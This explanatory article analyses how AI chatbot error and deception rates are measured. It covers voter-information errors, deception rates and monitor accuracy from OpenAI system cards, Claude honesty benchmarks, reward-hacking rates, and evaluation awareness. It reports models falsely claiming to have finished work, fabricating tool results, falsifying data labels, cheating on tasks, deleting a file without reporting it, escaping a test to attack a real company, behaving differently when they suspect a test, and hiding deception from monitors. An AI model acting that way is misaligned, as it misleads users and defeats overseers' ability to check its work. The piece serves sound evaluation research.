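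The testers also found that 5.9% of answers, about two-fifths of the faulty ones, contained errors that could have misled a voter, for example into missing a deadline or going to vote on the wrong day. Claude gave registration deadlines for a Michigan congressional district that were later than the real ones. Deadlines that were too early would only have led people to register early, but a voter who trusted these could have registered too late.

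The results varied widely between chatbots. Claude gave wrong or outdated information one time in three, Copilot one time in four and ChatGPT one time in ten. A voter normally asks only one of the seven chatbots, so the 13.9% average matches few voters' experience. An average for all voters would have to weight each chatbot by how many voters use it.

Anthropic disputed Claude's result. Part of the test used the company's developer interface, which lets software send questions to a model without the website or app that most people use. Anthropic said that some of Claude's safeguards may therefore have been inactive (McQue, 2026, *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*). This objection concerns the model's setup, not whether the questions were typical.

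The nonprofit replied that it had obtained comparable results on Claude's web interface, which largely answers the objection if it asked enough of the same questions there. The dispute also affects the 13.9% average. Assuming all seven chatbots answered the same number of questions, Claude produced about a third of the faulty answers, and the average would fall to about 10.6% if Claude's true rate were the same as ChatGPT's.

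## Tests built to make a model deceive, and deception in real conversations

OpenAI's GPT-5 system card defines deception as a response that misrepresents the model's internal reasoning or the actions it took. A chatbot that gives a voter the wrong registration deadline may have relied on an outdated page, but if it also claims to have checked the state's website when it didn't, its response is deceptive under this definition.

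A false statement alone doesn't meet that definition. If a model repeats a wrong date it has learned, the answer is an error but matches the model's reasoning. A model that gives the right deadline but invents the visit to the website has deceived the user, although a grader who checked only the deadline would find nothing wrong. Graders compare the answer with a record of the model's reasoning and actions, so they don't have to decide whether the model intended to mislead.

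Training can teach a model to deceive. If a grader can't tell a finished task from a confident but false claim to have finished it, the model earns the same reward for both. OpenAI found that o3 sometimes claimed to have completed tasks it hadn't.

### What one false report can show

A single factual error is usually weak evidence about a model's other answers. A model that gets the year of an obscure award wrong may still be reliable on tax rules. A model's false report about its own work can be stronger evidence, because the same tendency could affect any task that goes badly. OpenAI argues in the GPT-6 Astra card that deception is a plausible proxy for a general tendency to put finishing a task ahead of safety, and notes that a model is harder to supervise when it misreports its work. The headline of Cawley's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (2026) makes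 a similar argument about cheating.

A false report is weaker evidence of deception if an honest model would often produce the same report by mistake. Suppose a tester thinks there is a 10% chance that a model routinely hides its failures, and that such a model would file a false report on half of all impossible tasks. If an honest model would mistakenly file one on only 1% of those tasks, a single false report raises the tester's estimate from 10% to 85%. If an honest model would do so on 25% of them, the estimate rises only to 18%.

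The rate of deception in ordinary use also depends on how often conversations contain a failure that the model could conceal. Suppose 2% of conversations do, and the model conceals half of those failures. It then deceives people in 1% of conversations. If people start giving the same model long coding jobs, and 40% of those jobs contain such a failure, the rate for those jobs is 20%, even though the model still conceals only half of the failures.

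### Both rates for GPT-5 Thinking and o3

The GPT-5 card gives deception rates for the same two models in tests built to elicit deception and in real use. In one test, coding tasks contained an obstacle that the model couldn't remove, such as missing network access. In another, the browsing tools were broken. A third used CharXiv, a set of questions about scientific charts, with all the images removed. For the real-use rates, OpenAI ran an automated monitor over a large set of representative conversations.

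| Setting (2025) | GPT-5 Thinking | o3 | o3's rate ÷ GPT-5 Thinking's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding tasks with an obstacle | 17% | 47% | 2.8 |
| Broken browsing tools | 11% | 61% | 5.5 |
| Missing images | 9% | 87% | 9.7 |
| Representative conversations | about 2.1% | about 4.8% | 2.3 |

The percentages are shares of responses. GPT-5 Thinking had a lower deception rate than o3 in every setting, though the gap varied a lot. Of the three tests designed to elicit deception, the one with missing images produced o3's highest rate and GPT-5 Thinking's lowest.

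Training probably explains part of this pattern, because OpenAI had rewarded GPT-5 Thinking for admitting failure in coding tasks with obstacles, tasks with broken tools and requests with missing content. The three tests cover the same situations, so they measure what the model learned in that training better than its honesty in general. The gain was much smaller on AbstentionBench, a set of questions that have no proper answer or leave out necessary information. GPT-5 Thinking abstained on 53% of the questions where it should have, compared with 44% for o3.

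Dividing by a fixed number does not convert the elicited rates into real ones, as was also the case in OpenAI's replay study. o3's deception rate on the missing-image test was 18 times its rate in representative conversations. Dividing GPT-5 Thinking's 9% on that test by 18 would predict a real rate of 0.5%, about a quarter of the rate the monitor measured.

### How far to trust the monitor

The 2.1% is the share of responses that the monitor flagged, and the monitor makes mistakes. OpenAI checked it on an internal set of deceptive and non-deceptive conversations and estimated a precision of 81% and a recall of 84%. Precision is the share of flagged responses that really are deceptive. Recall is the share of deceptive responses that the monitor flags. If both figures held in real traffic, then

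true rate = flagged rate × precision ÷ recall,

which gives 2.1% × 0.81 ÷ 0.84, or about 2.0%. The correction is small because the false alarms and the missed cases nearly cancel out.

But precision can be much lower in real traffic, because it depends on how common deception is. The left column below describes an invented test set in which 5% of responses are deceptive. The right column shows the same monitor, with the same recall and the same false-alarm rate on honest responses, on traffic where it flags 2.1% of responses.

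| | Invented test set | Real traffic |
|---|---|---|
| All responses | 5,000 | 100,000 |
| Deceptive responses | 250 | 1,288 |
| Deceptive and flagged | 210 | 1,082 |
| Honest but flagged | 49 | 1,018 |
| Precision | 81% | 52% |

In this example, GPT-5 Thinking's true rate is about 1.3%. The same calculation for o3 gives about 4.5%, so o3 deceives 3.5 times as often as GPT-5 Thinking, not 2.3 times. False alarms make up a larger share of GPT-5 Thinking's measured rate, which hides some of its improvement over o3.

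OpenAI doesn't report what share of its test set was deceptive. If half of it was, the monitor must have flagged about 20% of the honest conversations in the set. In real traffic it flagged only 2.1% of all responses, so the honest conversations in the test set would have to be much harder to judge than ordinary ones. The 81% would then be a poor guide to precision in real use.

Recall may also differ in real traffic, because some deception is harder to spot. OpenAI tested a later monitor, which looks for several kinds of misbehavior by coding agents, on real internal transcripts. It caught 97.6% of clearly serious cases but 69% of borderline ones. If the GPT-5 monitor caught only half of the deceptive responses in real traffic and its precision stayed at 81%, the true rate of deceptive responses would be 3.4%.

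The monitor also relies on the model's written reasoning, and OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to include incriminating information there. A drop in the flagged rate from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra could therefore mean that Astra deceives less or that its reasoning reveals less of its deception.

The flagged responses also vary in seriousness. GPT-5 Thinking did worse than o3 in one category, where the model decided not to cite sources although its instructions required them. OpenAI says that in many of these cases there was no relevant source to cite. A user would probably care less about such an omission than about a false claim that a program had passed its tests.

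### Later OpenAI models

To test GPT-5.5, OpenAI replayed representative ChatGPT conversations and looked for several kinds of deception. It found that some kinds were more common than with GPT-5.4 Thinking and others less common. "Fabricated facts", which are statements that the model's own reasoning contradicts, appeared to be more common.

OpenAI disputes that increase. It believes removing personal details from the conversations may have created false positives, which may have affected the two models differently. This could happen if a model filled in a missing name and the grader counted the name as fabricated. OpenAI also warns that all these estimates are probably biased, because replaying GPT-5.4 Thinking on its own conversations gave rates that differed from its real rates. A measurement on GPT-5.5's real conversations would help settle whether the increase is real, because the model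 answered those with the personal details still in place.

OpenAI describes two tests of GPT-6 Astra's honesty toward users. The first, on coding tasks, counts misleading final reports, such as false claims that the model checked something or is still working in the background. The second gives the model a task that needs web search, disables search, and counts final answers that don't mention that it was unavailable. At maximum reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol's failure rate was four times Astra's on the first test and ten times on the second.

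OpenAI warns that it chose the coding tasks to elicit dishonesty and doesn't expect the rates to match those in production. It also left out of the tests the standard instructions its products use to prevent this kind of deception. People who use Astra in ChatGPT should therefore encounter less deception than occurred in the tests, even on equally difficult tasks.

Apollo Research, which tests models for strategic deception, found a much larger gap in a simulated research project on the welfare of AI models. Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs (0.17%) and Sol in 36 of 100. When the prompt explained the harm that inaccurate data would do, Astra falsified nothing in 20,000 runs. But in some conversations after the first set of runs, Astra repeated its false claims to a person or withheld a correction.

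The improvement was smaller when OpenAI replayed 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff. Its monitor flagged minor misbehavior in 19.46% of Sol's runs and 13.62% of Astra's, so Sol's rate was only 1.4 times as high. These flags cover more than deception, but OpenAI lists overstated confidence and exaggerated claims of success as typical examples. Flags for more serious misbehavior fell by about half. GPT-5 Thinking's advantage over o3 was also smaller in representative conversations than on the three tests OpenAI designed to elicit deception.

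### Honesty tests on Claude models

MASK, a benchmark from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, separates lying from ignorance. Testers ask a model a question neutrally, then ask it again under pressure to answer differently, such as instructions to protect a company's reputation. The answer under pressure counts as a lie if it contradicts the neutral answer, whether or not the neutral answer was true.

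Anthropic reports MASK alongside tests with missing inputs, in which a user refers to a document that isn't there or asks for something that needs a tool the model doesn't have. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, gives these shares of honest responses.

| Test | Best earlier Claude model | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| MASK | 95.4% (Opus 4.5 and Haiku 4.5) | 95.4% |
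| False premises | 76.0% (Opus 4.6) | 80.0% |
| Missing context | 80.8% (Sonnet 4.6) | 93.8% |
| Missing tool or ability | 61.8% (Haiku 4.5) | 84.8% |

Mythos Preview showed no improvement on MASK, but when tools were missing it failed less than half as often as the best earlier model. Earlier models had often made up tool results, such as database output, and presented them as real. The best earlier model also differed from test to test. If one general trait determined all four scores, the same model would probably have led on most of them.

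A model that is good at admitting when context is missing can still write dishonest summaries. Of the models before Claude Fable 5, Sonnet 4.6 was the best at admitting that context was missing, yet Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026) reports that 65.2% of the model's summaries in a coding test were dishonest. The rate for Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, was 4.6%.

*Mythos 5 Failure Log* (2026) describes Anthropic's account of 886 internal sessions in which Claude Mythos 5 did real work. The model sometimes presented guesses as facts and skipped checks that would have taken almost no effort. In an automated assessment of the same model, Anthropic found a low level of misaligned behavior, including deception. These findings are compatible, because a behavior can recur across hundreds of sessions and still be uncommon. The sessions can reveal kinds of dishonesty that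 testers hadn't thought of, but a list of failures doesn't show how often they occur.

### Gray Swan's cheating rates

Developers ran or commissioned most of the tests above. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which publishes results for models from several companies. One of its benchmarks measures reward hacking, in which an agent takes a shortcut that satisfies the scoring system without doing the job properly. For this benchmark, the tracker reports the share of runs in which each of 20 models cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios.

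*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports cheating rates from 0.8% of runs for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Rates also differ widely between models from the same company. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs, far less than Gemini 3.8 Flash, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 cheated in 14.1%, compared with 4.1% for Claude Opus 5.5. Faisal gives a range of 1.2% to 7.8% for Opus 5.5. If this is a standard 95% interval, the model's true rate could plausibly be anywhere in that range. Small differences among the lowest rates are therefore uncertain, but chance can't explain the gap between 4.1% and 62.8%.

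The percentages are averages over runs, although Faisal describes them as shares of scenarios. One scenario out of 25 would already be 4%, but a score as low as 0.8% could come from a model that cheats in 20% of runs of one scenario and never in the other 24.

Gray Swan describes the tasks as ordinary, but its researchers wrote them, and each scenario counts equally no matter how often similar situations occur at work. So the 62.8% doesn't mean that Gemini 3.8 Flash cheats on most of the jobs people give it.

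Cheating isn't always deceptive. In one scenario, an agent told to free up storage space deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, then finished without filing a report. If it had reported the deletion, it would still have broken a rule, but its user could have tried to repair the damage.

The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports that all five models tested by Britain's AI Security Institute took forbidden shortcuts in cybersecurity tasks. When testers asked the models afterwards whether they had cheated, they said that what they had done was wrong less than half the time. The models had no instructions to cheat, and the institute treats its cheating rates as lower bounds because its monitor may miss some cases. The models' answers are harder to interpret, because a model that describes exactly what it did and argues that the rules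 allowed it has poor judgment but hasn't concealed anything.

### Honesty under pressure or honesty in use

Those who give more weight to rates from tests built to elicit deception argue that trust requires honesty under pressure. Most requests give a model no reason to misreport, so a low average in real use may show only that the model had few failures to hide. People depend most on an agent's report when something has gone wrong and they can't easily check, and the tests imitate that situation.

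According to Faisal, Anthropic published research in August 2026 in which models that learned to cheat during training went on to more serious misbehavior. This is also some evidence for the argument from disposition. The research shows what training a model to cheat can cause, but it doesn't show that every model that cheats on a test has the same problem.

The opposing view is that contrived scenarios may reveal confusion or a reaction to being tested. Confusion plausibly explains much of o3's 87% rate on missing images. Questions about a chart normally come with a chart, and a model may produce a typical answer without its reasoning reflecting that the image is missing. That answer is a bad hallucination, but it is weak evidence that the model would hide a failed safety check.

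Models' awareness of being evaluated is a growing problem in testing the newest models. Apollo found references to a possible evaluation in Astra's reasoning in 41.1% of samples at one high reasoning setting and 50.6% at the maximum. Because of this awareness and the short testing period, Apollo concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehavior weren't substantial evidence about its alignment either way. In its assessment of Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reported both a marked improvement in hallucination and significantly more verbalized awareness of evaluation than in earlier models.

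Bad test results still matter despite this objection, because a model can mistake a real situation for a test. The AI Security Institute gave Astra simulated cybersecurity challenges, in which it created fake identities to deceive software developers. Astra often considered that the setting might be simulated, which would make the result less worrying if it deceived people only in simulations. But the institute notes in the OpenAI card that in earlier security incidents, other companies' models wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before exceeding their permissions. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped from it and attacked a real company, Hugging Face.

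A high elicited rate therefore deserves weight, at least until someone has ruled out confusion. A very low rate is less reassuring, because a model that recognizes the test may behave well only during the test. Real-use rates avoid most of that problem, but they depend on a monitor, and nobody outside the company can check its precision and recall in real traffic.

### Evidence that would separate the two views

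Testers could check for confusion by asking about a missing image in pairs of prompts, only one of which includes a clear message that the image failed to load. If a model invented a description only when the message was absent, confusion would be the better explanation. If it invented one in both cases and its reasoning acknowledged the message, that would be much stronger evidence of dishonesty.

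Measuring the effect of test awareness requires a different comparison, between the same scenario with and without signs of a test. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, calls consistent behavior across the two versions "evaluation invariance" and argues that Anthropic's latest card lacks evidence about it. In Anthropic's audit of Claude Mythos 5.2, awareness of a test appeared to shape a substantive choice in 43% of transcripts, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. But cheema found little or no estimate of whether that awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

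The missing estimate matters a great deal. Suppose an audit with that much awareness found deception in 2% of transcripts. The rate without awareness could be anywhere from zero, if awareness caused all of the deception, to 45%, if awareness prevented deception in every transcript it influenced.

In OpenAI's replay of coding tasks, Astra received 53% fewer serious flags than Sol overall and about 57% fewer on tasks where neither model's reasoning showed awareness of an evaluation. This suggests that awareness didn't cause the improvement, although the models may have been aware without mentioning it in their written reasoning.

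The most direct evidence would come from comparing many models' deception rates on hard tests and in real conversations. If the models that deceive most on the tests also deceive most in conversations, including on kinds of task that testers never tried, then the test rates reveal a disposition that matters in ordinary use. The GPT-5 card allows that comparison for only two models. The same model deceives more often in all four settings, but two models that differ in almost every part of their training aren't enough to tell how well one rate predicts the other.
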